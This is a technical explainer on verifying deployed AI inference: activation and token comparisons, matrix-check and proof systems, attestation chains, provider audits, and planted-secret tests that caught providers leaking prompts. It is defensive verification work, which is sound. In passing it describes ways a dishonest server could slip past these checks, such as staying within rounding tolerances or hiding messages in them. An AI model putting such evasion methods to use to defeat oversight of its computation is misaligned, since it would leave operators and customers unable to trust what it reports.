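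NEAR AI fixed the flaw on all its servers and reported it to SGLang's developers. It ended all active sessions, replaced its credentials and the agents' tokens, revoked the two exposed keys and took the old chat product offline. It also promised to analyse the inference software, where the flaw was, and the services around the TEE as rigorously as the TEE itself. These were the right first steps, but the company has not announced any new runtime checks or limits on what an inference server can reach, so another flaw in SGLang could again expose customers' requests to an intruder.

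## Checking the model's computation

If an intruder changes a program in GPU memory, or an engine mixes up two users' cache entries, the answers are wrong but the attestation report is still correct. Another kind of check tests whether the answer follows from the approved weights and the prompt. A trusted machine can repeat a sample of the work, a trusted execution environment (TEE) can check a GPU's results as they arrive, or the server can supply a mathematical proof.

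These checks can also catch cost-cutting and ordinary bugs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the model from choosing its most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. The paper also cites tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' tool calls were only 61–72% similar to a reference version's, by a coarse measure.

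### Why repeated runs differ

The simplest check is to run the prompt again and compare the answers, but they often differ even when nobody has tampered with the system. GPUs round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order depends on the GPU, the software and how many requests share a batch. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may change as a result. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model always took its top-scoring token.

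The verifier can avoid this by feeding the prompt and the server's answer into the model together instead of generating a new answer. It gets its own numbers for every position in one pass. This is the same operation as prefill, in which an engine reads a prompt. Prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation, because the GPU handles all the positions in parallel.

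### Comparing activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to choosing a token. Every 32 tokens, the server saves the 128 largest activations from the last layer, because rounding affects large activations least, and packs them into 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes the activations and rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits of the activations with matching exponents differ too much.

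Honest runs never differed in more than 28 exponents, even when the server and the verifier used different GPUs or different code for the attention step. When the researchers secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as one telling the model to praise tacos, at least 67 exponents differed. Swapping in a different model changed nearly all of them. The tests produced no false alarms and no misses, but none involved an attacker trying to stay below the thresholds. Ong and colleagues expect slight retraining to be much harder to detect, and they found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation.

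TOPLOC also can't show which model generated the text. A dishonest server could generate the answer with a small model and then run the large model once on the finished text. The activations would be genuine, and the server would still save money because prefill costs less than generation.

### Fixing the random numbers

Token-DiFR closes this gap by making the server's random choices repeatable. At each position, the model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Most engines add random noise to each logit and choose the token with the highest total. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls the amount of noise. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number for the random generator, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce it. If ℓ is a token's logit and *g* its noise, the server's choice gets the score

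δ = (highest ℓ + *Tg* that the verifier finds) − (ℓ + *Tg* of the server's token)

In this made-up example, *T* is 1:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | δ if the server chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 4.00 | 0.30 | 4.30 | 0 |
| grey | 3.50 | 0.79 | 4.29 | 0.01 |
| green | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 2.20 |

Rounding could explain an output of "grey" but not "green". Zhao and colleagues' fuzzer ignores near-ties for a similar reason. More than 98% of an honest server's tokens matched the verifier's exactly, so a compromised server would have little room to hide stolen data in its choice of words.

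The verifier caps extreme scores, averages all the scores over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold set from honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues also tested Activation-DiFR, which compares activations compressed by a random projection. It doesn't need the seed and sends 25–75% less data than TOPLOC, but it can't be used to identify who wrote the text either. The figures below show roughly how much text is needed for near-perfect detection with at most 1% false alarms.

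| Fault | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit | 300 tokens | 2 to 4 tokens |
| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 tokens | not checked |
| 8-bit KV cache | 1,000 to 5,000 tokens | 4 to 20 tokens |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | a few thousand tokens | not checked |

The temperature fault was hard to detect in Qwen3-30B-A3B when honest servers used a mixture of GPUs, because the ordinary differences between those servers were larger. A 1% false-alarm rate is also high for routine monitoring. Testing 1,000 batches of text a day would produce about ten false alarms, so a verifier would need a stricter threshold or a second test.

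The verifier must have the weights, the full prompt (including any hidden instructions) and the sampling settings, and Token-DiFR also requires the seed. Outsiders can check open-weight models, but only the owner or an auditor with the weights can check a closed one. At temperature zero there is no sampling noise, so a customer can test an open model without knowing the seed. But a dishonest provider could pass this test by running the real model only for requests at temperature zero.

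### Exact replay between parties that don't trust each other

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) warns that a server could exploit any tolerance for rounding differences to send hidden messages or add unreported work to a batch. Cankaya found that a verifier can reproduce results from vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers bit for bit, provided the verifier knows how the original run was set up and the software avoids operations whose order depends on timing. The verifier doesn't need identical hardware, because a program that imitates several types of NVIDIA GPU can replay the run. The rounding errors then become evidence of which hardware and software did the work.

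The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, has published a draft inspection system that relies on exact replay. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, designed it for a treaty between rival states that don't trust each other's chips:

1. Simple devices on the data centre's network links hash the traffic going in and out. The inspectors receive only the hashes.
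2. The inspectors later pick hashes at random. The operator has to bring the original data into an isolated computing area inside the data centre.
3. A very small trusted computer, the instructor, gives the inputs to a fast but untrusted GPU server, the executor. It withholds the recorded output.
4. The instructor compares the executor's result with the recorded output.
5. At least three separately sourced systems do this work. The operator trusts one, the inspectors another and a third party the last. No verdict leaves the area unless they agree.

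This design keeps the trusted computing base (TCB) small because the instructor only moves and compares data, while the GPU, its driver and the inference engine stay outside it. Withholding the output stops a compromised executor from copying it. An executor programmed to make the same change as the original server would still pass, so it matters that the systems come from different suppliers. Cankaya's conclusion that an executor without the output can pass only by computing correctly is therefore too strong.

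For an exact replay, the operator has to record the GPU type, the exact weights, how the model was split across GPUs, the software versions and the size of each batch. Only the batch size changes while the server runs, so logging adds little work.

Random sampling keeps the number of records to replay manageable. If 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, the inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of all records are false, regardless of the total number of records. That would be enough for a treaty meant to detect large-scale cheating, but not for finding a single altered answer. Nobody has yet built the whole system, and the draft leaves open how to install and power the isolated area securely.

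### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Replay usually happens later, on a sample. A TEE on the server's CPU could instead check the GPU's work before the answer leaves the machine, but the TEE is far too slow to repeat all of it. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, and in 1977 Rusins Freivalds published a way to check a matrix product that is faster than recomputing it.

Suppose the GPU returns *C* as the product of matrices *A* and *B*. The TEE picks a random vector *r* and checks whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the check takes three matrix-vector products, or about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the standard method of computing *AB*.

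For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the GPU returns 51 instead of 50.

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | no |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | yes |

If *C* is wrong anywhere, one trial with a random vector of zeros and ones misses the error at most half the time. This is because the possible vectors form pairs that differ only in the entry that multiplies a given wrong entry of *C*. Switching that entry changes *Cr* − *A*(*Br*), so the difference is zero, and the error is missed, for at most one vector in each pair. The probability that twenty independent trials all miss is at most 1/2²⁰, just under one in a million. The twenty trials take about a billion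 multiplications, 1/68 of the work of computing the product.

The GPU must not have access to *r* before it returns its result. If *r* were (1, 0), a GPU with access to it could change anything in the second column without being caught. An operator who tapped the CPU's memory, as in the TEE.fail attack, might be able to read *r* and cheat this way.

### When the numbers are rounded

The one-in-a-million figure assumes exact arithmetic, but a GPU's rounded results would often fail a test for exact equality. Earlier systems avoided the problem by converting weights and inputs to integers. This doesn't work well for attention, the step in which a model weighs earlier tokens against one another, because attention uses exponentials.

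*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriAttn, which draws the entries of *r* from a normal distribution and accepts the result if every entry of *Cr* − *A*(*Br*) is within a tolerance ε of zero. Let σ be the size of the error in the worst row of *C*, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors in that row. A wrong result passes one check with probability at most 2Φ(ε/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

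| Error σ | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing ten |
|---|---|---|
| half the tolerance | 95% | 63% |
| equal to the tolerance | 68% | 2% |
| ten times the tolerance | 8% | about 1 in 100 billion |

VeriAttn checks the exponentials differently. Attention gives each earlier token a score *s*, and the GPU returns *y* = eˢ. The TEE picks a secret whole number *a* for each *y*, raises *y* to the power *a*, multiplies the results together and takes the logarithm. This should equal the sum of the products *a* × *s*, apart from rounding. The TEE needs only one logarithm per row of scores instead of an exponential for each score. Without the secret numbers, the GPU could double one *y* and halve another, and the errors would cancel.

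Chen and colleagues tested VeriAttn on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using an Intel TDX virtual machine with one GPU. With 6,000-token prompts, the first token arrived 2.60–3.38 times sooner than with the earlier method, in which the TEE computes the exponentials itself. With 10,000-token answers, the average time per token was 3.86–5.42 times shorter. They compared VeriAttn only with other verified systems, so the results don't show how much slower it is than an ordinary GPU server.

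For a 14-billion-parameter model reading a long prompt, VeriAttn checked the exponentials in 0.12 seconds, compared with 2.34 seconds to recompute them in the TEE. When the researchers altered random GPU results by about 1%, or by 0.01 for small values, VeriAttn detected the change in all 1,000 trials of each check. It never rejected a correct result. This is good evidence that VeriAttn catches hardware faults, but weaker evidence that it would catch an attacker, who would choose many small errors that stay within the tolerance and push the answer in one direction.

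VeriAttn works with any GPU, including older ones without a confidential mode. But the GPU handles unencrypted data, and the paper explicitly leaves the privacy of prompts and weights to other methods.

### Proofs that anyone can check

With a cryptographic proof, the verifier doesn't have to trust a TEE or see the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. To prove an answer, the provider writes the model's computation as a very large set of equations between integers and commits to every value in them. The verifier checks random combinations of the equations, much as Freivalds' test does. The random numbers come from a hash of the commitments, so the provider can't choose them freely and anyone can check the proof later. If the proof also reveals nothing about the secret values, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

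Early systems were slow. zkLLM took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Ong and colleagues estimated that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prove, but they counted a separate proof for every token. One pass can cover a whole finished answer, as Cankaya assumed in cost estimates for MIRI.

FlashProve, from Anthropic, proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71–93 times the prefill time of an ordinary eight-GPU server. The proof hides the model's weights and takes up about 18.8 MB, according to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). Anthropic has proved the protocol sound in Lean, a proof-checking language, but has only tested the programs that implement it. Each proof checks only one token by default. FlashProve doesn't check random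 sampling, and if the server cuts an answer short, the proof still passes as a proof of a shorter answer.

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the whole answer, including the random choices and the point where it stops. Proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41–50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Sable does its arithmetic modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, so a larger total wraps round to a small number, as on a clock. Solberg had to prove that no value in the equations can grow that large, because otherwise a dishonest provider could pass off a wrong sum as correct. Sable suits open models, because its proofs aren't zero-knowledge and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights.

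Both systems prove the computation of an integer version of the model, which can behave differently from the original. Sable's version chose the same top token as the original 32-billion-parameter model at only 86.3% of positions. A provider has to serve the integer version to every customer, or its proofs won't match its answers.

Some designs are faster but give a weaker guarantee. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to all its intermediate values and then reveals the ones along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM to prove an answer from a 7-billion-parameter model. But the guarantee depends on a statistical assumption about how models differ, and the proof reveals some of the weights.

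### What FlashProve-Next changes

Song, an independent researcher, published FlashProve-Next in November 2026, separately from Anthropic's project. The server still runs the ordinary floating-point model, but it records intermediate results and commits to them, and a background program proves a random sample of the steps. Each step starts from the inputs the server recorded and has its own rounding tolerance, so small differences don't build up from layer to layer. In tests on five models, the tolerances rejected none of about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix computation.

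Song aims to catch a provider that gets at least half of the computation wrong, and takes 105 samples from each of three parts of the work. The chance that all 105 samples miss the errors is at most 1/2¹⁰⁵, so even a cheater who makes 2⁶⁴ attempts has less than a one in a trillion chance of succeeding. But a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Lowering the threshold to one tenth requires 2,073 samples in total instead of 315 and makes proving about 6.6 times slower.

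The limit makes sense against a provider that saves money by using a cheaper model for whole answers. It gives almost no protection against an intruder who inserts one malicious command into a long piece of code. Song states that FlashProve-Next doesn't try to prevent small changes to the output.

Proving an answer from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took about 570 seconds, 103 times as long as generating it, even in a mode with fewer samples and a weaker guarantee. Song therefore suggests proving at most 1% of answers, which would still roughly double the computing power a provider needs. Recording the intermediate results slowed a 4-billion-parameter model by 1–13%.

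Song has formalised much of the protocol in Lean, but the faster version lacks a full proof that it hides the secret values. Its soundness also depends on an unproved assumption about how it combines data of different sizes. The largest model with a proof of a whole answer has 4 billion parameters, and that test used only six samples. For a 30-billion-parameter model, Song proved only individual multiplications, with the weights involved made public. A provider of a large closed model couldn't yet rely on the protocol.

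### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Extra work | What the verifier has to trust | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples | about one prefill pass per sampled answer | its own machine and copy of the weights | rare changes, and changes no larger than rounding differences |
| TEE checking a GPU | checks on every answer | the CPU's TEE and the checking program | errors within the tolerance |
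| Full proof | roughly 40 to 90 times the original computation | the cryptography and the checking program | anything the proof's statement leaves out |
| Sampled proof | about 100 times generation in Song's test | the same, plus the stated rounding limits | faults below the chosen fraction |

The ratios for proofs use different baselines, so they don't show which system is faster. An operator checking its own servers already has the weights, prompts and seeds, so it should start with Token-DiFR, which needs no changes to vLLM. Proofs are worth the overhead mainly when the provider won't share its weights and the customer won't trust the provider's hardware.

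An approved model that already contained a backdoor would pass these checks, just as it would pass a check of its weights' hashes. The checks also don't show that prompts stayed private or that the server did nothing besides run the model. "Zero-knowledge" means that the verifier learns no secrets from the proof, but the server can still read every prompt. An engine that sent a copy of each prompt to a thief would return the same tokens as an unmodified one, so the intruder who could watch requests on NEAR AI's server could have done so without causing any of these checks to fail.

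## How outsiders verify deployed systems

Even if a provider runs all of these checks on its own servers, customers may still have to trust its account of the results. Attestation gives customers a hash signed by the chip, but the hash is useful only if they can find out which program it belongs to and what that program does with a prompt. Outsiders can trace the hash back to source code that somebody has read. They can also test how the service behaves, for example by planting false secrets in prompts. In 2026 both methods exposed failures at providers that had promised privacy, including some that rely on trusted execution environments (TEEs).

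### From a signed hash to source code

A complete chain has four links:

1. The developer publishes the source code, and reviewers read it.
2. Anyone can build the program from that source and get an identical file, so the attested hash belongs to the code that the reviewers read.
3. The developer enters the hash of every release in a public log.
4. The user's app sends nothing unless the attested hash is in the log.

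The second link usually breaks because of incidental differences between builds. Compilers record the date or the name of the build directory, and packaging tools add files in whatever order the disk returns them. Two people who compile the same code five minutes apart can get different files, and they can't tell from the hashes alone whether the difference is a date or a backdoor. A reproducible build holds constant the date, the paths, the order of files and the exact version of the compiler and every library.

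If several people rebuild a release and compare their hashes with the developer's, tampering on the developer's build machine would show up as a mismatch, but a backdoor in the compiler would not if everyone used the same compiler. Closed software is a bigger problem for inference engines. Rebuilding one for an NVIDIA GPU means downloading NVIDIA's closed libraries and including them in the build the same way, so the matching hash covers a lot of code that no outside reviewer has read.

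CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) tested how much an outsider can verify on a commercial cloud. The testers started standard Ubuntu in an Intel TDX virtual machine on Google Cloud and compared the signed registers with the values they expected.

| What the register measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Virtual firmware at launch | matched, using Google's own tool, but part of the firmware's source is closed |
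| Platform settings and early startup events | not calculated in advance, because they vary too much |
| The file containing the kernel, startup files and settings | matched exactly |

An outsider could therefore confirm that the machine ran Google's firmware, but not find out everything the firmware does. CENSUS also points out that Intel holds the key that certifies each machine's attestation key, and could certify another one. CENSUS advises clients to check the measurements themselves instead of accepting a verdict from Intel's online service. That protects against mistakes by the service, but not against Intel itself, because Intel could forge a report containing all the expected values.

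The third link, the transparency log, is a hash tree like the one dm-verity uses for disks. Suppose it holds the hashes of four releases, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Its root is H(H(*a* || *b*) || H(*c* || *d*)). To prove that *c* is in the log, the log's operator sends *d* and H(*a* || *b*), and the client recomputes the root. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles, so for a log of about a million releases it takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A similar proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's, so the operator can't delete a release without being detected.

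The operator could still keep two logs and show one of them only to a chosen victim. Clients can guard against this by requiring independent witnesses to sign each root. Even an honestly kept log only preserves evidence of a malicious release; it doesn't block the release, and someone still has to examine the evidence.

The app that does the final check usually comes from the company being checked. Meta writes WhatsApp and Apple writes the iPhone's software, so either could remove the check in an update. But these updates go to millions of people and researchers analyze them, which makes a removal harder to hide. A chat service on a web page offers less protection because the provider can send each visitor different code at every visit.

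| Missing link | What the operator could do |
|---|---|
| Published source | hide code that stores prompts in a binary that outsiders can only disassemble |
| Reproducible build | publish harmless source and run something else |
| Transparency log | use a special signed version for one customer, which nobody else ever sees |
| Client that refuses unlisted software | run anything, because the app sends the prompt regardless |

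An operator who can recognise a particular user could also send that person's requests to a machine with tampered hardware. Apple's service therefore passes traffic through a relay that another company runs. The relay hides the user's network address from the server that processes the prompt, and it cannot read the prompt itself. To catch one person's requests, the operator would have to tamper with a large share of its machines.

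### Four services compared

| Service | What the provider publishes | Who controls the root of trust | What an outsider can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | server images in a transparency log, and part of the source | Apple | whether attested software is in the log, and what the images contain |
| Google's Private AI Compute | a description of the design | AMD for the processor, Google for its TPU accelerators | very little about the code |
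| WhatsApp's Private Processing | a white paper, and hashes of approved images in a third-party log | AMD and NVIDIA | whether attested software is in the log |
| OpenPcc | source code and build settings | Intel and NVIDIA | the whole system, on their own hardware |

Apple publishes more of what it runs than the other large companies do. In 2024 it released tools for running the server software on a Mac, published the source of some security components, and offered up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws. But according to *OpenPcc*, much of the surrounding code and the build process remain private, so researchers can inspect a software image but can't rebuild it. Apple also designs the chip and issues its certificates, so a customer who suspects Apple has no independent party to ask.

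Google's service encrypts prompts on the way to an attested machine, but Google publishes neither binaries nor source code, so outsiders have nothing to compare the machine's measurements with. Customers can read NCC Group's 2025 assessment of the service but can't repeat it. NCC Group found a timing leak in the relay that hides users' addresses, and three faults in the attestation code that could interrupt the service. Google considered the leak low-risk because traffic from many users adds noise.

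WhatsApp's service separates the roles better, because Meta runs the servers while AMD and NVIDIA certify the chips. This depends on the chip makers' keys staying secret. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports another attack, Mior, that lets a malicious host forge AMD attestation reports.

OpenPcc is the easiest of the four to inspect, but it is a research prototype with no public service. Users would have to check the build and settings of each operator who deploys it.

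*Confidential Inference Systems*, a white paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, presents what they call a sketch, or reference design. It doesn't describe a service that anyone can use, so users have no server to attest, though the paper often appears in lists of such services. The threat analysis is not a full security review, and the design leaves out the connections between accelerators, which large models need.

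### A comparison by one of the competitors

*OpenPcc* grades six earlier designs and itself on seven properties:

- *End-to-end encryption:* only the inference machine can read the prompt.
- *Non-retention:* the machine erases the prompt and its KV cache before the answer leaves.
- *Reproducible builds:* outsiders can rebuild every binary and get the attested hash.
- *Anonymity:* requests carry nothing that identifies the user.
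- *Attestation:* hardware-signed evidence shows what is running.
- *Separation of trust:* the company that runs the service doesn't also vouch for the hardware.
- *Open hardware:* anyone can buy the machines it needs.

| Design | Encryption | Non-retention | Builds | Anonymity | Attestation | Separation | Open hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | part |
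| Anthropic | part | part | no | no | no | yes | part |
| Apple | yes | yes | part | yes | yes | no | no |
| THOR | yes | part | yes | no | no | no | part |
| SPRINT | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Steiakakis and Vasiliadis | part | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenPcc | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

THOR and SPRINT protect prompts with cryptography instead of a TEE, and THOR produces only about 0.2 tokens per second. Steiakakis and Vasiliadis run an inference program inside Intel's older SGX.

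OpenPcc's developers chose the properties, built a system to satisfy them and then gave it full marks. The grades rest on public documents, so they compare claims about each design, not how well it works. Some grades contradict the paper's text. Google gets full marks for separation of trust, but the text criticises Google for controlling the hardware's root of trust. A grade of "part" would be fairer, since AMD vouches for the processor and Google for the accelerator. Anthropic gets no marks for attestation, although the text lists it among three designs that provide it. THOR gets no marks for separating trust in the hardware, although the text says its cryptography removes that problem entirely.

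OpenPcc rates itself generously in at least two places. Its anonymity depends on a third-party relay, which the paper puts outside the system's trust boundary, so whoever deploys OpenPcc has to find a trustworthy one. Its reproducible build can't include the source of NVIDIA's closed software. The list of properties is still useful as a set of questions to ask a provider, though the table leaves out WhatsApp's service and has no column for independent audits.

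### What audits found and missed

| Audit | Scope | Findings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | WhatsApp's service before launch | 28 problems, eight of them severe | Meta restricted environment variables, added fresh random values to reports and listed its authorised chips |
| NCC Group | WhatsApp's service | the host could add network interfaces, and clients accepted outdated images | Meta removed the interfaces and gave images expiry dates |
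| NCC Group | Google's Private AI Compute | a timing leak and three attestation faults | Google rated the leak low-risk and began work on fixes |
| CENSUS | Intel and NVIDIA attestation on Google Cloud | attestation worked, but outsiders could not verify some firmware | CENSUS sent its first version to Google and Intel for comment |
| Kang and co-workers | six TEE-based inference systems | nine recurring types of failure | they went on to develop proofs about the software |

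The number of findings is a weak indicator of which service is safest. Twenty-eight problems in one audit may reflect careless engineering or thorough auditors, and an audit covers only the version the auditors examined.

The six-system audit is the most worrying because the same failures recurred across products. In some cases, verification passed even though the server ran the wrong model or nobody had checked the generation settings. In others, there was no evidence that the attested CPU and the attested GPU had worked on the same request. The attestation was genuine in such cases, but the client drew a conclusion that the evidence didn't support.

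Smaller providers have had much less professional scrutiny. NEAR AI and Phala both build on the software dstack, which the firm zkSecurity audited in 2025. Miller knows of no other professional audit of these providers' software and no bug bounty that covers it. Volunteers do most of the reviewing, using public code and attestation records.

NEAR AI's own report on the November breach did not explain the flaw in SGLang, but Miller, an outsider, worked out the cause from the company's public configuration files. SGLang has an administrative function for updating weights that can run incoming data as code. The function is supposed to require a password, but NEAR AI had never set one. The attacker reached an administrative function of this kind through a second flaw, in NEAR AI's proxy.

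A company called teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every NEAR AI image since July. In August it reported that SGLang's control functions needed no password, and in September it noted that only the proxy blocked access to them from the internet. It missed both the function that could run code and the hole in the proxy. NEAR AI should have acted on the missing password alone, since setting one is easy and an attacker could read the same public files.

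In November 2026, the security researcher KTibow reported a flaw in Venice, a company that resells NEAR AI's and Phala's inference with end-to-end encryption. The user's app supplies a key for encrypting the answer, but the key travels outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrites the field that contains it. An insider at Venice could substitute another key and read the answers. Four other reviews missed the flaw, and Miller admits that one of them was his.

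Phala's case is different because the protection was not fully in use. An attacker who broke into its monitoring dashboard could read requests on a server running in a developer mode that bypasses normal protection. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar bypasses in Phala's production traffic. Miller concludes that the TEE would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. That is probably right, but customers' protection depends on how the system is actually deployed, and a client that accepts a server in developer mode has not verified that normal protection is on.

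### Tests that must fail

A verifier that accepts every server passes any test with an approved one. NVIDIA's *Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a checklist for confidential GPU clusters, therefore requires tests with deliberate faults as well as a normal run. In the normal run, the container attests, the key service releases a test key and the model answers requests. Each of the following faults must then lead to a refusal:

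| Deliberate fault | What a refusal protects against |
|---|---|
| An altered guest image | unapproved software receiving the model's key |
| A GPU outside confidential mode | prompts and weights reaching an unprotected GPU |
| Expired certificates or reference data | acceptance of a platform that nobody has checked recently |
| The wrong runtime setting in Kubernetes | a container starting outside a confidential virtual machine |
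| An administrator running `kubectl exec` | someone opening a command line beside the model |

These are good tests because each checks a promise the provider makes to customers. The last test would have exposed the weakness Schambach and colleagues described, which lets a Kubernetes administrator read data inside a confidential virtual machine. The checklist also includes exact software versions, the hash of the guest image and a record of the results, so an auditor can tell whether the deployed machine is the one that passed.

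But NVIDIA assigns the tests to the equipment maker, the integrator and their engineers. A customer learns the results only if one of them shares the records. The list also omits two failures that audits have found: a replayed old report and an approved image with a known flaw. It has no check for missing passwords on the inference engine.

Customers can run the opposite test on the client by setting up a server with an unlisted image, pointing the app or client library at it, and seeing whether the client sends the prompt. They don't need the provider's permission if the client lets them choose the server. This tests whether the client checks the server's image before sending data, which is the step attestation most depends on.

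### Planting secrets in prompts

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports a test of AI providers that used planted secrets and did not rely on the providers' attestation. Between July and November 2026, HD Moore and his team at the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and working login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. If anyone opened the link or tried the keys, Dragos could tell which prompt they came from.

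*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing prompts from three hosting companies, the first since mid-July. None of the companies knew until Dragos told them. The largest theft took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including about two hundred planted Amazon keys, and the attackers tried some of the keys within hours. The companies handled real customers' requests alongside Dragos's, so the attackers almost certainly copied the customers' requests too.

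Other leaks involved no break-in. anoni.net's *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) describes a marketplace that passed each request to the cheapest seller. The sellers, apparently individuals on home internet connections, could read and keep customers' prompts by turning on logging. The researchers set up test servers, and the sellers tried to log in to them. One Chinese AI lab's systems extracted links from more than half the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or zero data retention (ZDR).

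OpenRouter responded on 22 November with *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), which announces that it removed three providers and took 125 endpoints (each one provider's offering of one model) off its zero-retention list. It removed some endpoints only as a precaution, so 125 is not the number that failed. OpenRouter plans to run similar tests itself and to check whether providers forward requests to third parties. Endpoints must pass validation before they return to the list, but OpenRouter has not explained what that involves.

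Some providers have since given their own accounts. MiniMax stated on 24 November that its security monitoring had stored links from forwarded requests, including some marked for zero data retention (ZDR), and had automatically opened some of them. It turned this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. It found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties, except through the opening of links. Together AI reported a leak of prompts from June and July. Kang notes a separate case in which the software company Notion disclosed that Fireworks AI had kept data despite a zero-retention contract.

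A positive result from these tests is strong evidence. A thief who uses a planted key must have obtained the prompt, regardless of the provider's policy or attestation. An opened link is weaker evidence because a security scanner can open it without anyone reading the prompt. The MiniMax case still matters because a system that stores links from a prompt retains part of that prompt.

Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, because a provider that secretly trains on prompts has no reason to try the keys. Spreading the prompts over time helps more than sending them in large batches. If a theft lasts two hours, a tester who sends one prompt a day at a random time has a one in twelve chance of hitting it, while a tester who sends one every hour is certain to.

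The results also don't show that TEE-based providers are less safe than others. Phala was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed, although TEE-based providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. Miller calls TEE-based providers overrepresented among those removed, but three removals are too few to support any conclusion about the technology.

When someone sends prompts through a reseller, every company along the route can read the whole prompt and answer unless the user's app encrypts them for the final machine. Without that encryption, attestation of the final machine doesn't stop resellers from reading the prompt.

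### Requirements for the most dangerous models

Customers mostly want their prompts kept private. Governments and developers also worry about the theft of weights, which requires much stricter security to prevent. RAND's top security levels, SL4 and SL5, call for TEEs with protection against physical attack, but Intel and AMD don't promise that protection for their current server chips. Operators have to compensate with guards, seals and control of who enters the building.

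The first version of a standard for SL5 appeared in 2026. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as building secure data centres and buying suitable hardware, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. No developer has to reach it by then. Some of the requirements may need help from governments.

The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at leading AI developers does not reach Security Level 5 (SL5). The group, which has more than 50 participants, is developing the SL5 standard and aims to let American labs switch to that level within three to six months of deciding to do so. Software operators could make many of the changes in this report in that time, but they could not build a data centre.

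European rules require less. *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), from the European standards body ETSI, is for designers of AI platforms for data centres and network edges. Its requirements cover the integrity of startup data and models, protection of data during processing, isolation on accelerators and a bill of materials for each model. The detailed procedures for confidential computing and measured boot are in an annex marked "informative", meaning they are guidance and designers may use other methods.

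The EU's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Developers of the most capable models agree to define which attackers, including insiders, their security should withstand, and to report to the EU's AI Office. The public gets a summary at most, so the code lets a regulator question developers but doesn't let customers check a server.

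### What developers disclose

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, written in mid-2025 by Nevo, who worked on RAND's report, criticised the leading developers' public commitments. Nevo wrote that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 is meant to stop opportunistic professional hackers, but not criminal syndicates or insiders. Nevo also wrote that OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These are criticisms of published plans. A company may do more than it has promised, but outsiders have no way to know whether it does.

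Anthropic gave more detail in May 2025, when it announced stricter protection for its most capable model at the time. The measures included limits on outbound traffic from the systems that hold the weights, but the public has only Anthropic's statement that the limits exist. An assessor with network access could test the limits by trying to send out a large dummy file.

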